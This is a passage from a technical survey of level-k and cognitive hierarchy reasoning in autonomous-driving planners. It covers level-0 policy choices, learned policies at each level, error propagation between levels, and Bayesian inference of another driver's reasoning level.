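Lee and colleagues rejected random action as the level-0 policy for grid operators because operators' training shapes what they do even when they suspect nothing. Random action is even less suitable for driving, because a level-1 driver who thought everyone else steered and braked at random would mostly learn to keep away from them.

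Treating other cars as parked gives more sensible behaviour. Tian and colleagues call such a driver aggressive, because it drives as if everyone else will give way. That description fits at a crossing, where a car assumed to be parked is never expected to arrive. On a highway, the same assumption would probably make the driver cut in front of faster cars, because it doesn't expect them to catch up, but also brake for a car ahead that is moving at the same speed.

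With this starting point, level-0 and level-2 drivers behave much alike, so researchers have kept only one of the two alongside level 1. *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2018) kept levels 1 and 2 as its two types of driver. *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sankar and Han, 2019), which covers highway lane changes, kept levels 0 and 1. The aggressive driver is therefore level-2 in the roundabout planner and level-0 in the highway planner.

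Other rules start from the payoffs. An optimistic driver picks the action with the best possible outcome, a rule known as maxmax. A cautious driver picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which is maxmin. A third rule, minimax regret, picks the action that could turn out least far short of the best choice in hindsight. In the intersection game, going pays 3 at best and −10 at worst, and yielding pays 1 at best and 0 at worst. The level-0 rule then determines what drivers at every higher level do:

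| Level-0 rule | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Goes | Yields | Goes | Yields |
| Cautious | Yields | Goes | Yields | Goes |
| Least regret | Yields | Goes | Yields | Goes |
| Random | Goes half the time | Yields | Goes | Yields |

A driver who yields could be at level 1 if level 0 is optimistic, or at level 2 if level 0 is cautious. A planner that assumes both the wrong level-0 rule and the wrong level may therefore still predict the right action. Correcting only one of the two mistakes would then make its prediction worse.

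### What may count as level-0

More detailed level-0 rules can predict people better, as Wright and Leyton-Brown found for one-shot games. But a detailed enough rule might contain hidden reasoning about other agents, and then an agent's level would no longer equal its number of reasoning steps. Checking whether the rule mentions beliefs doesn't help, because another rule that does mention them may describe the same behaviour.

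Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, proposed a test based on how an agent's behaviour changes with the payoffs. They call a rule strategic if it meets two conditions:

- **Other responsiveness.** There are two games that differ only in the other agents' payoffs, and the agent behaves differently in them.
- **Dominance responsiveness.** Suppose that in one game an action beats every alternative whatever the others do, and in another game some alternative always beats it. The agent must behave differently in the two games.

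The second condition is a minimal form of self-interest. An agent that chooses at random fails both.

Wright and Leyton-Brown then define an elementary rule as one that reduces each outcome's payoffs to one number and chooses using only those numbers. The optimistic, cautious and least-regret rules are elementary because they use only the agent's own payoff. The rule of a considerate driver who aims for the highest total payoff across everyone, without predicting what others will do, is also elementary. They prove that a dominance-responsive rule is strategic exactly when it is not elementary. The result requires a condition that prevents a rule from encoding two payoffs in one number, such as 3 and 1 as 3.1, and decoding them later. Under a slightly stronger version of that condition, combinations of several elementary rules are also non-strategic.

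The proofs cover one-shot games, so they apply to driving only by analogy. But they suggest that a driver can watch other cars closely and react to them, as the highway drivers of Li and colleagues do, and still be level-0, because positions and speeds are not payoffs. The driver stops being level-0 when it predicts what others will do from what they want.

The choice of level-0 also determines where strategic reasoning begins. If level-0 agents ignore their own payoffs, a level-1 agent's best response is the same whatever the others want, so strategic behaviour starts only at level 2. Li and colleagues use a braking rule of this kind, and their level-1 driver would drive the same way if every other driver's goals changed. In the planner of Tian and colleagues, level-0 cars pursue their own reward, so a level-1 car has to work out what the others are trying to do, which takes more reasoning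 than level 1 does in Li and colleagues' model.

### Level-0 drivers with two modes

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior*, doubt that people who can watch an encounter unfold would limit themselves to rules as simple as maxmax. Their level-0 driver follows a two-state automaton, a small machine that switches between waiting and proceeding. The driver scores the safety of each possible movement from −1 to 1, according to how close it would come to the other car, and has a safety aspiration, the lowest score it will accept. There are two automata:

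- The accommodating driver waits if it can do so safely enough, and otherwise proceeds.
- The non-accommodating driver proceeds if it can do so safely enough, and otherwise waits.

A driver can also switch to the other automaton, perhaps out of impatience, but Sarkar and colleagues do not model when this happens.

A level-1 driver doesn't know the other driver's aspiration but can narrow it down. If a non-accommodating driver waits when the safest way to proceed scores 0.1, and later proceeds when it scores 0.3, its aspiration must be at least 0.1 and below 0.3. More generally, the consistent-belief theorem of Sarkar and colleagues places a non-accommodating driver's aspiration between the highest score at which the driver has waited and the lowest at which it has proceeded. For an accommodating driver, the limits come from the safety of waiting, although the paper's formula and its verbal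 description differ on which limit is the upper one.

The theorem assumes that the driver's aspiration stays the same and that one automaton produced the whole history. If the driver changes automaton partway, the level-1 driver may find no aspiration that fits the history. For example, if the driver waits at one moment and proceeds at a later moment with identical safety scores, no single aspiration fits both actions under either automaton.

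A planner cannot be sure that the other driver is level-0 either, so Sarkar and colleagues add a robust layer. It uses five models of the other driver: the two automata, a level-1 driver, and two kinds of equilibrium player who accept actions that are good enough. It discards every combination of model and aspiration that conflicts with what the driver has done so far. For each remaining combination, it assumes the most favourable action the combination allows. It then picks the movement whose lowest score across the combinations is highest. This is less cautious than preparing for the worst action anyone could take.

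Sarkar and colleagues tested the models on 1,678 recorded encounters between turning and oncoming vehicles, at a busy Canadian intersection and at several in Germany. Each encounter lasted six seconds, with a decision every two seconds. A model matched an encounter if some choice of aspirations allowed what the drivers did. The table shows the percentage of encounters each model matched.

| Model | Canada, left turns | Canada, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
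|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic level-0 | 33 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
| Accommodating automaton | 82 | 91 | 92 | 82 |
| Non-accommodating automaton | 18 | 9 | 8 | 18 |
| Quantal level-k (λ = 0.5) | 34 | 43 | 38 | 44 |
| Level-1 above the automata | 55 | 65 | 51 | 53 |
| Equilibrium with good-enough safety | 69 | 90 | 70 | 53 |
| Robust layer | 56 | 67 | 52 | 53 |

The two automata together account for every encounter, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude that they describe level-0 driving very well. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one automaton prefers waiting, the other prefers proceeding, and the aspiration can take whatever value fits, so few encounters could have failed to match. The accommodating automaton fits well mainly because most turning drivers give way to oncoming traffic. Fitting recorded behaviour is also easier than predicting what a driver will do next.

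The comparison with quantal level-k is also uneven, because that model had to give the observed behaviour a probability of at least one-half, while the others only had to allow it. The equilibrium model matched many encounters, but only by assuming that drivers had average aspirations between −0.84 and −0.94, which means they would accept almost any risk.

Sarkar and colleagues also ran the models as planners in three simulated situations that often lead to crashes. The robust layer and the level-1 planner above the automata generally got the desired outcome more often than the other planners. Crashes occurred in only one situation, in which a car in the wrong lane tries to merge just before an intersection. There the robust layer crashed in 5.3 percent of runs and the level-1 planner in 5.2 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for quantal level-k. The difference arises largely because the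 planners model level-0 drivers differently. Quantal level-k assumes optimistic drivers who push ahead, so it holds back, while the other two planners allow for drivers who might give way. The equilibrium planners crashed in only 0.7 and 2.2 percent of runs, but they were given every driver's aspiration in advance, which a car on a real road would not have.

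## Learned single-agent policies inside a level-k planner

Most of the level-0 drivers described so far follow hand-written rules, such as braking when the car ahead is close. A single-agent policy, which is learned by treating every other agent as part of the environment, can replace those rules or supply the levels above them. A robot can learn one by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning) or by copying recorded behaviour (imitation learning).

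Learned policies can enter a level-k planner in four places:

- A learned policy can serve as level-0, with every higher level computed from it.
- Reinforcement learning can find the best response at each level.
- Learned policies can guide a search that the planner runs during the encounter, and shorten it.
- A single neural network can contain all the levels, with each stage of the network responding to the output of the stage before.

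### A learned policy as level-0

To build a level-0 policy from recordings, an engineer takes three steps:

1. Collect recorded situations s and the action a that a driver took in each.
2. Adjust a neural network π₀ until it gives the recorded actions as much probability as possible, which means maximising the sum of log π₀(a | s) over the recordings.
3. Freeze the network and compute levels 1, 2 and so on as best responses, exactly as with a hand-written rule.

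Reinforcement learning can also supply the bottom level. Schwartz, Kurniawati and Hutter (2023), in *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning*, trained their lowest policy for simulated cars against cars that moved at random. They call this policy level 0, but it is a best response to random movement, so it is level 1 by the definitions used here. Level numbers from different papers are comparable only if level 0 means the same thing in each.

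### Training each level by reinforcement learning

Once the lower levels are frozen, reinforcement learning can find the best response to them without a formula for the transition probabilities. One common method, Q-learning, estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the learner has received a reward r and reached a new state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

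r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. If an action earns 2 now and the best next action is worth 10, then with γ = 0.975 the target is 11.75. Deep Q-learning stores the estimates in a neural network instead of a table, so the learner doesn't need to visit every state.

Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, used this method to give simulated highway drivers a wider view. The highway drivers of Li and colleagues noticed at most five nearby cars. Those of Albaba and Yildiz notice up to nine, including cars two lanes away. Even with every distance and relative speed sorted into three categories, a driver on a five-lane road can make about 1.9 billion different observations, which is too many for a table. The training goes as follows:

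1. Write a level-0 rule. The driver brakes hard if the car ahead is close and getting closer, brakes gently in milder cases, speeds up if the road ahead is clear, and never changes lanes.
2. Put one learning driver on a circular 600-metre road with 125 level-0 drivers. Train it for 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, with penalties for crashes, short headways and effort and a reward for speed. The result is the level-1 policy.
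3. Repeat among level-1 drivers to get level 2, and among level-2 drivers to get level 3.

Training each level took about 20 hours on one computer. The trained drivers choose actions using the same exponential formula as quantal response, so they pick better actions more often but not always. Strictly speaking, they therefore do not best respond.

Albaba and Yildiz then compared the policies with recordings of 2,168 drivers on the US 101 highway and 1,835 on Interstate 80. For each state that a driver had visited at least three times, they tested statistically whether the driver's actions there could have come from the model. They counted the state as a success if the test did not rule the model out. They repeated the comparison with a minimum of five visits. The table shows the average percentage of successes per driver.

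| Policy | US 101, 3 visits | US 101, 5 visits | I-80, 3 visits | I-80, 5 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact distances and speeds | 76.7 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 64.5 |
| Trained on three categories | 40.2 | 34.8 | 46.4 | 41.9 |
| Random choice | 34.0 | 20.5 | 14.9 | 6.3 |

The 77 percent success rate measures how often the model passed the test, not the share of actions it predicted. With only three observations, the test can rule out very little, so random choice passes a third of the time on US 101. The trained policies still beat random choice clearly, and by more when the test is stricter. But they were compared only with random choice, so the results don't show whether three levels describe drivers better than one round of training would, or better than the level-0 braking rule alone.

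### Merging into dense traffic

*Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) instead uses levels to give a learning car more varied traffic to practise in. A broken-down vehicle blocks the car's lane, and the car must move into a neighbouring lane where gaps are 1 to 6 metres. Every half second it picks one of three target speeds and decides whether to change lanes. A standard car-following formula handles braking for the vehicle ahead, so the car doesn't have to learn that.

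The two lanes have different tasks, so the levels alternate between them. Odd-level drivers merge and even-level drivers keep their lane. The curriculum works like this:

1. Fill both lanes with level-0 drivers, which follow hand-written rules. Draw their parameters at random, including how likely they are to yield, so that some are much more cooperative than others.
2. Train a merging driver in this traffic. This is level 1, and it is the same as standard reinforcement learning.
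3. Train a lane-keeping driver in traffic where the merging cars are level-0 or level-1. This is level 2.
4. Continue up to level 5. For level k, draw the other drivers' levels uniformly from 0 to k − 1, and start from the weights of the last driver that learned the same task.

Each driver trains against all the levels below it, so this method is closer to the cognitive hierarchy model than to level-k, though it weights those levels equally instead of using a Poisson distribution.

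Bouton and colleagues tested each policy in 500 simulations at each traffic level, with 50 other cars. Traffic at level k contained drivers of every level from 0 to k. A run succeeded if the car merged and stayed in the new lane for five seconds. The level-1, level-3 and level-5 policies all succeeded in more than 90 percent of runs at every traffic level. Level 5 was hardly better than level 3, but both did better than level 1 in higher-level traffic, even when it included drivers they had not trained with.

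All the learned policies crashed in more than 2 percent of runs. Bouton and colleagues suggest addressing the remaining crashes with an emergency braking system or a better-designed reward. A rate of 2 percent is ten crashes in 500 runs, so small differences between the levels could be due to chance. The level-3 driver also started from the level-1 driver's weights, so part of its advantage may come from extra training rather than from the variety of traffic.

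### Guiding a search during the encounter

A trained policy always reacts to a given observation in the same way, or with the same probabilities. A planner that can compute during the encounter may do better by simulating actions before choosing one. Monte Carlo tree search does this by simulating many possible continuations, most of them following actions that have gone well in earlier simulations. Without guidance, it uses much of its computing time on poor actions.

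Schwartz and colleagues use learned policies as the guide. Their planner assumes that the other agent follows one policy from a known set for the whole encounter. Three steps take place in advance:

1. Train the set of policies. In their driving and pursuit tests, these are five successive levels.
2. Play every pair of policies against each other 1,000 times and record U(i, j), the average return of the planner's policy i against the other agent's policy j.
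3. Build a meta-policy, a rule for how much to rely on each of the planner's policies. Against policy j, policy i gets a weight proportional to exp(U(i, j)/T), where T is set to 0.25.

For example, if the planner has two policies with average returns of 1.0 and 0.5 against a level-1 driver, the first gets e² (about 7.4) times as much weight as the second, or 88 percent versus 12 percent. The second still gets some weight because the averages cover whole encounters, and a policy that is worse overall may be better from the current position.

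During the encounter, the planner repeats the following until its time runs out:

1. Draw a guess about what it cannot see, namely the true state, the other agent's policy and what the other agent has observed.
2. Simulate forward from there. The other agent acts according to the guessed policy. The planner picks the action with the highest value of Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average return of action a so far, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, N(a) is the number that tried a, and c is a constant. P(a) is the probability that the meta-policy gives to a, mixed equally with random choice.
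3. On reaching a point that no earlier simulation has reached, stop and use the learned policy's own estimate of the return from there.
4. Add the result to the averages along the path.

The planner then carries out the action it tried most often. The learned policies predict the other agent, suggest actions to try, and save the planner from simulating every encounter to its end. Because P(a) includes a random share, the search never permanently rules out an action. Schwartz and colleagues proved that, with enough time, the search approaches the best possible play, provided that the other agent's policy is in the set and the starting probabilities are right.

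The search also avoids a weakness of Tian and colleagues' intersection planner, which held the other car's plan fixed for a second at a time. In this search, the simulated driver responds to each move, so the planner can find that edging forward makes a level-1 driver brake.

In two of the grid worlds used for testing, driving and pursuit, the other agent was equally likely to have any of the four lowest levels, and the planner also had the fifth. With equal planning time, the planner scored higher than an adapted version of an earlier search method in every environment. Given 20 seconds a step, it looked about 13 steps ahead, while the earlier method looked about 5. The suggestions seem to matter more than the shortcut in step 3, because the earlier method did worse when given the learned estimates without the suggestions. A car in traffic could not wait 20 seconds, but the tests also covered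 planning times as short as a tenth of a second.

### Levels as stages of one network

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and engineers have to guess what real drivers care about. Huang, Liu and Lv (2023), in *GameFormer*, avoided most of this by building the levels into a network that learns from recorded traffic. The network produces predicted paths instead of policies:

1. An encoder turns the map and the recent movements of all road users into a shared summary of the scene.
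2. The level-0 stage uses the summary to predict several possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each.
3. The level-1 stage receives the summary and the level-0 paths of everyone else, and predicts new paths.
4. Each further stage does the same with the paths from the stage before. The last stage gives the planner's own path and its forecast for the others.

Every stage is trained to match what the recorded drivers did. From level 1 upwards, training also penalizes passing too close to the paths the previous stage predicted for others.

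On a Waymo test of predicting two interacting road users up to eight seconds ahead, GameFormer had the smallest position errors of the methods compared, averaging 0.916 metres. The next best, an older network called MTR, averaged 0.918 metres but was better at identifying which of its predicted paths was most likely. On the nuPlan planning benchmark, GameFormer came third of the five planners listed.

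*ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) applies the same idea to a newer kind of driving network. It builds on DriveLaW, which predicts how the scene will look and uses that prediction to plan. DriveLaW already had a module that plans for the car itself. ReWAM adds a module that predicts the paths of up to ten surrounding road users, and connects the two so that each can respond to the other. At each level, both modules take in the paths that the previous level produced for everyone else. The dataset's annotations supply the other road users' current positions, which a real car would have to detect for itself.

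ReWAM scored 90.6 out of 100 on the NAVSIM benchmark, which combines measures such as collisions, comfort and progress over about 12,000 scenes. DriveLaW scored 89.1 and the best rival 90.4. The table shows how both networks did with different numbers of levels. For GameFormer, the results come from planning in 400 recorded scenes with a lot of interaction.

| Highest level | GameFormer, error in planned path (m) | GameFormer, collision rate (%) | ReWAM, NAVSIM score |
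|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.946 | 3.84 | – |
| 1 | 0.885 | 3.05 | 90.03 |
| 2 | 0.853 | 2.77 | 90.48 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 2.69 | 90.55 |
| 4 | 0.833 | 1.98 | 90.64 |
| 5 | 0.817 | 2.45 | 90.64 |
| 6 | 0.821 | 2.38 | – |

Huang and colleagues suggest that four levels work best because people reason only to a limited depth. This is doubtful, because six levels worked best on their prediction task and people in experiments rarely get beyond two or three. The best number of levels may instead depend on the network and the amount of data. Huang and colleagues themselves attribute the worse results with eight levels to unstable training and overfitting.

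The gains seem to come partly from handling interaction. When Huang and colleagues kept four stages but stopped passing the predicted paths between them, the collision rate rose from 1.98 to 2.95 percent. However, removing only the penalty for close passes raised it to 4.17 percent and made four levels no safer than none, even though the planned paths stayed almost as accurate.

ReWAM improved most on DriveLaW, by 4.6 points, in the 553 scenes with the most critical interactions. But it also gained 1.5 points in scenes with no interaction, and only 0.6 in scenes with a medium amount. It had already made more than half of its overall gain at level 1. Some of the improvement must therefore come from something other than deeper reasoning about others.

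### Anticipating the other agents' next update

When several agents learn at the same time, each one usually adjusts its policy to what the others are doing now. The others are adjusting too, so every update is slightly out of date. Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply the level-k recursion to the update itself. Let θᵢ be the weights of agent i's policy and Jᵢ its expected total reward. The update is

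θᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = θᵢ + η ∇Jᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾),

where θ₋ᵢ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ stands for the other agents' weights after their level k−1 update, ∇ gives the direction in which changing agent i's own weights raises its reward fastest, and η is the step size. At k = 1 this is the usual method. At k = 2, each agent works out where the others' usual update would take them, returns to its own starting weights, and takes one step suited to the others' new policies.

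In a simple example from the paper, two agents moving on a plane get the most reward by heading for where the other will be. With the usual update, each aims at where the other was going before the update, so they miss each other. Each further level of reasoning brings their headings closer to the straight line between them.

The levels converge to a single update if the step size η is less than 1/(L(n − 1)), where n is the number of agents and L measures how sharply one agent's best direction changes when the others' weights change. With five agents, the step size may therefore need to be a quarter of what it would be with two. Reddi and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the agents approach a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by making a small change to its own policy.

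They added the method to several existing algorithms and tested it in cooperative tasks. With k = 2, one version matched or beat every other algorithm tested on nine of 11 maps based on the video game StarCraft II. Another version matched or beat the others on all eight maps of a second StarCraft benchmark, and on two of the hardest maps it was the only algorithm to win more than 5 percent of games. Raising k above 2 usually improved results only slightly, and training time grew roughly in proportion to k.

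The levels here count steps of anticipation during training, not how an agent reasons during play. The method is designed to reach equilibrium, which level-k models were meant to replace as a description of people. Training also requires access to every agent's weights, which is possible when one company trains a team of robots together, but a planner has no such access to a human driver.

### Counting the same reasoning twice

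A policy copied from human recordings already includes some strategic reasoning, because the recorded drivers were reacting to each other. This makes it a less ideal level-0, even though it describes how people really drive. Suppose that drivers who reach the unsignalled intersection together go 15 percent of the time. They mostly hold back because they know the other driver might go, so the 15 percent already reflects their reasoning about each other.

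A planner one level above this policy sets p, the probability that the other driver goes, to 0.15. That is below the threshold of 3/14, so the planner goes and earns 3 − 13 × 0.15 = 1.05 on average. A planner two levels above assumes that the other driver is level-1 and will certainly go, since going is the best response to p = 0.15. It therefore yields and earns only 0.15 on average, because real drivers still go 15 percent of the time. Its forecast is wrong because it adds a step of reasoning that the 15 percent already reflects.

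An imitated level-0 policy is therefore harmless, and even desirable, if the planner computes only one best response to it. Using the higher levels to predict people is a mistake. The level numbers also would not measure depth of reasoning, since the imitated policy averages over drivers who may reason to different depths. If the imitated policy changes with what other drivers want, it may count as strategic under Wright and Leyton-Brown's formal test, in which case it is not level-0.

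GameFormer and ReWAM largely avoid this error by fitting every level to the same recordings. In the example, training would pull each level back towards 15 percent. But then the levels no longer represent people who reason to different depths. Ma and colleagues assume that the recorded drivers were all best responding to one another, which makes the recordings a Nash equilibrium. Their levels are better understood as rounds of correction to one forecast. GameFormer's level-0 stage may also already contain reactions, because its input includes everyone's recent motion. For instance, it can learn that drivers slow down for a car that has started to edge in.

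Another approach builds the levels first and adds human data afterwards. *CHARMS* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rule-based level-0 driver and trains level-1 and level-2 drivers by reinforcement learning. It then adjusts the level-2 drivers to match recordings from real highways, with a penalty for moving far from the weights learned in that training. Human reactions never enter level 0, so the hierarchy doesn't count them twice. However, the adjusted level-2 driver is no longer a best response to level 1.

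The levels in CHARMS differ in reward as well as reasoning depth. Level-1 drivers are rewarded only for their own outcomes, while the reward for level-2 drivers also includes their effect on the cars behind them. In simulation, the trained drivers were much safer than other learned planners, but the surrounding cars followed a fixed rule, so the test gives little evidence of how well the trained drivers reason about other people.

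### Usual behaviour and responses to something new

Recordings can show what drivers usually do without showing how they would respond if the planner did something different. Suppose half of all drivers are willing to let a car in, and they signal this by easing off the accelerator slightly. Human drivers merge in front of them only when they notice this signal. In the recordings, every driver therefore makes room when a car merges in front of them.

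A network that misses the slight change in speed will learn that nosing in always works. If a planner acts on that, half the drivers it meets will be unwilling to let it in, and p will be 0.5 instead of 0. The network's forecasts were perfect for the human drivers in the recordings because those drivers nosed in only when the other driver was willing. The forecasts fail for a planner that noses in regardless, and more recordings of the same kind would not fix this.

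Conditional prediction, in which a network forecasts the others' paths for each candidate plan, can make the same mistake. Huang and colleagues criticise it for a different reason, which is that only the planner influences the others. Their own network models influence in both directions but still learns only from recordings. Ma and colleagues say that what their network has learned can stand in for best responses only within the range of behaviour that the recordings cover.

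Reinforcement learning in a simulator can train a level-1 driver against moves that no human driver has tried, and the driver's responses follow from a goal. Those responses are realistic only if the engineers chose the right goal and the right level-0 policy.

The usual tests can't show which approach predicts responses better. When Huang and colleagues tested their planner in recorded Waymo scenes, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths regardless of what the planner did. NAVSIM also scores plans against traffic that doesn't react. The nuPlan benchmark includes a test with reacting vehicles, but a program controls their reactions. Finding out how people respond to a new manoeuvre requires testing it with people, in a driving simulator or carefully on the road.

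### Errors outside the training data

A learned policy may behave arbitrarily in situations unlike those it trained on, and small mistakes tend to lead it into such situations. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the simplest imitation policy planned paths that led to a collision only 4.25 percent of the time when it started from recorded positions. When it drove the car, so that each action affected its next position, it completed none of the scenes without crashing or leaving its route.

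Errors can also pass from one level of the hierarchy to the next, and whether they grow depends on the game. In the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, an error of 9 in the expected level-0 average shifts the level-1 guess by 6, the level-2 guess by 4 and the level-3 guess by 2.7. If an agent's best response is instead 10 minus twice the other's action, the error doubles at every level. At the intersection, a small error in p usually doesn't change any action, but if it moves p across the 3/14 threshold, it reverses the action at every level above.

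Reinforcement learning adds a further risk because it rewards any behaviour that works, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the surrounding policies. For example, if the recordings contain no car cutting in one metre ahead, the imitated level-0 driver might happen to brake hard whenever that occurs. A level-1 learner will then learn to cut in at one metre regularly, because doing so always opens a gap. A level-2 learner in that traffic will learn to brake whenever a neighbour drifts towards its lane. Both policies are good responses to the level below, but neither resembles human driving.

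None of these papers measures directly how errors grow from level to level, though several of their methods should limit the damage:

- **More varied training.** Bouton and colleagues mix all the lower levels and randomise the level-0 drivers, so a learner cannot rely on the quirks of one policy. Li and colleagues' level-1 highway driver had no such protection.
- **Human data at every level.** When Huang and colleagues matched only the last stage of their network to the recordings, its collision rate rose from 1.98 to 3.53 percent.
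- **A check before acting.** Huang and colleagues also added a conventional planner that refines the network's path using explicit costs. This raised the share of scenes their system completed from 73 to 94.5 percent. It raised a rival's share from 68 to 92 percent, so the check mattered far more than the choice of network.

Searching during the encounter, as Schwartz and colleagues do, can correct a poor suggestion about the planner's own actions, but not a wrong model of the other agent, because every simulation relies on that model. They tested this by retraining the other agents' policies with the same method and levels but a different random seed, which changes details such as the network's starting weights. The planner's returns fell significantly, although it still did better than the earlier search method. So two policies with the same level and training method can behave differently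 enough to mislead a planner that models only one of them.

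## Inferring another agent's reasoning level during an encounter

A policy library holds a good response to each level, but the planner still has to know the other agent's level to choose the right one. A planner that always plays at one level can do badly when the other agent is not exactly one level below it. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason for estimating the other agent's level during the encounter.

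Misjudging another agent's level does much more harm in some games than in others. In *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025) simulated two drones chasing a third through a city. They trained evaders at two levels and a pursuit policy for each. With the right policy, the pursuers won 80 percent of encounters against one evader and 60 percent against the other. With the policies swapped, they won 10 and 3 percent.

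Mismatches hurt performance much less in *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Guan, Maity and colleagues, 2020), where one vehicle chases another across an 18 by 18 grid in gusty wind. Pursuers at each level from 1 to 6 played 1,500 games against a level-2 evader. The level-3 pursuer, which best responds to that evader, won 51.7 percent, and the least successful pursuer won 47.6 percent. Levels 4 to 6 came within a percentage point of level 3, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

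### Updating a belief over levels

The planner starts with a belief b(k), which is a probability for each level k. It then sees the other agent take action a in state s. A level-k agent would do this with probability πₖ(a | s), so the probability that the agent is level k and also takes action a is b(k) πₖ(a | s). Adding up this product over all the levels gives the total probability of action a. The updated belief is level k's share of that total:

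b′(k) = b(k) πₖ(a | s) / Σⱼ b(j) πⱼ(a | s).

This is Bayes' rule. The planner applies it after every observation, using the previous result as the new b. The calculation assumes that the agent's true level is among those in the sum and does not change between observations.

With two levels, it is easier to follow the odds. Dividing the formula for level 2 by the formula for level 1 cancels the sum:

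b′(2) / b′(1) = [b(2) / b(1)] × [π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)].

Suppose A meets the same driver, B, at the unsignalled intersection every day. B is either level-1 or level-2 and sometimes makes errors, so a level-2 driver goes with probability 0.9 and a level-1 driver with probability 0.1. The odds that B is level-2 are multiplied by nine each time B goes and divided by nine each time B yields.

A's decision depends on p, the probability that B will go today. If b is A's belief that B is level-2, then

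p = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.8b.

A should go only if p is below 3/14, which means b must be below 1/7. The table assumes A starts with even odds.

| What B has done so far | Odds of level 2 | b | p | A's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yield |
| Gone once | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | Yield |
| Yielded once | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Go |
| Gone once, yielded once | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yield |
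| Yielded twice | 1 to 81 | 0.01 | 0.11 | Go |

After a single yield, A goes the next day, even though one in ten of the drivers who yield on the first day is a level-2 driver who slipped. Going still gives A an average payoff of 0.66, compared with 0.18 for yielding. If the penalty for a crash is 100 instead of 10, A goes only if p, the probability that the other driver goes, is below 3 percent. A then never goes, however much it learns, because even a level-1 driver goes 10 percent of the time.

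If the model assumed that level-1 drivers never make errors, a single Go would rule out level 1 for good, even if B had only been distracted. Quantal policies, which Li and colleagues use, avoid this because they give every action a nonzero probability. But the formula treats errors at successive steps as independent, and in a real encounter they often are not. A driver who glances away for half a second may miss two quarter-second chances to brake. The formula would then multiply the odds of level 2 by 81 instead of 9.

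An earlier roundabout planner by Tian and colleagues raised the probability of whichever driver type better matched the last action. Bayes' rule also determines how large the increase should be, and gives no increase if both types would have acted the same way.

### Planning under the whole belief

Li and colleagues use the belief by choosing the plan with the best average result across the levels, weighted by how likely each level is. They treat the other driver's level as a hidden part of the state, which turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process. In their model the hidden level never changes during the encounter. The planner works as follows:

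1. Compute quantal policies for level-1 and level-2 drivers in advance, starting from a level-0 driver who treats other cars as parked.
2. Give each of the two levels a probability of 0.5.
3. Every second, update the belief and look for the three-second plan with the highest expected reward.
4. Reject any plan with more than a 1 percent chance of breaking a safety limit, such as bringing the centres of the two cars within 6 metres of each other at an intersection.
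5. Carry out the first second of the plan and start again from step 3.

Because of the safety limit, even an unlikely level can determine which plan the car uses. Suppose a plan has no chance of breaking the limit with a level-1 driver but a 20 percent chance with a level-2 driver. The car can use that plan only once its belief that the driver is level-2 has fallen to 5 percent.

In simulation, the car went ahead of a level-1 driver and let a level-2 driver go first, both when crossing an intersection and when merging. The simulated drivers followed exactly the policies the planner was choosing between, so these examples show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how it would do with a person who fits neither policy. With several other vehicles, the planner would have to estimate a level for each, and Li and colleagues expect the difficulty to be mainly computing time.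 *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* describes a roundabout model in which each vehicle holds a belief about the other's level.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, propose an approximation that requires less computation. They compute the value of each action against each level separately, then average these values, weighted by the belief over levels. This amounts to assuming that the level will be known after the next step, so the planner assigns no value to finding it out.

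Their belief is about the average level τ in a cognitive hierarchy model, and they update it from one round of play to the next. If the estimate starts at α/β, then after m rounds in which the other agent plays levels k₁ to kₘ it becomes

(α + k₁ + … + kₘ) / (β + m).

With α = 3 and β = 2, the estimate starts at 1.5. After rounds at levels 2, 2 and 1, it is 8/5, or 1.6. The other agent may play a different level in each round, and only its average level stays constant. The method needs to know which level the agent played in each round. Zhu and colleagues have left experiments to later work.

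### Actions chosen to reveal the level

In a merge, A can influence what it learns about the other driver, unlike at the intersection, where B chooses without seeing A's move. While A stays in its own lane, level-1 and level-2 drivers may both hold their speed, so A can't tell them apart. If A nudges toward the other lane, a level-1 driver will probably brake and a level-2 driver probably won't.

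Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans’ Latent States*, built a planner that rewards such probing. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the belief,

H(b) = −Σₖ b(k) log b(k).

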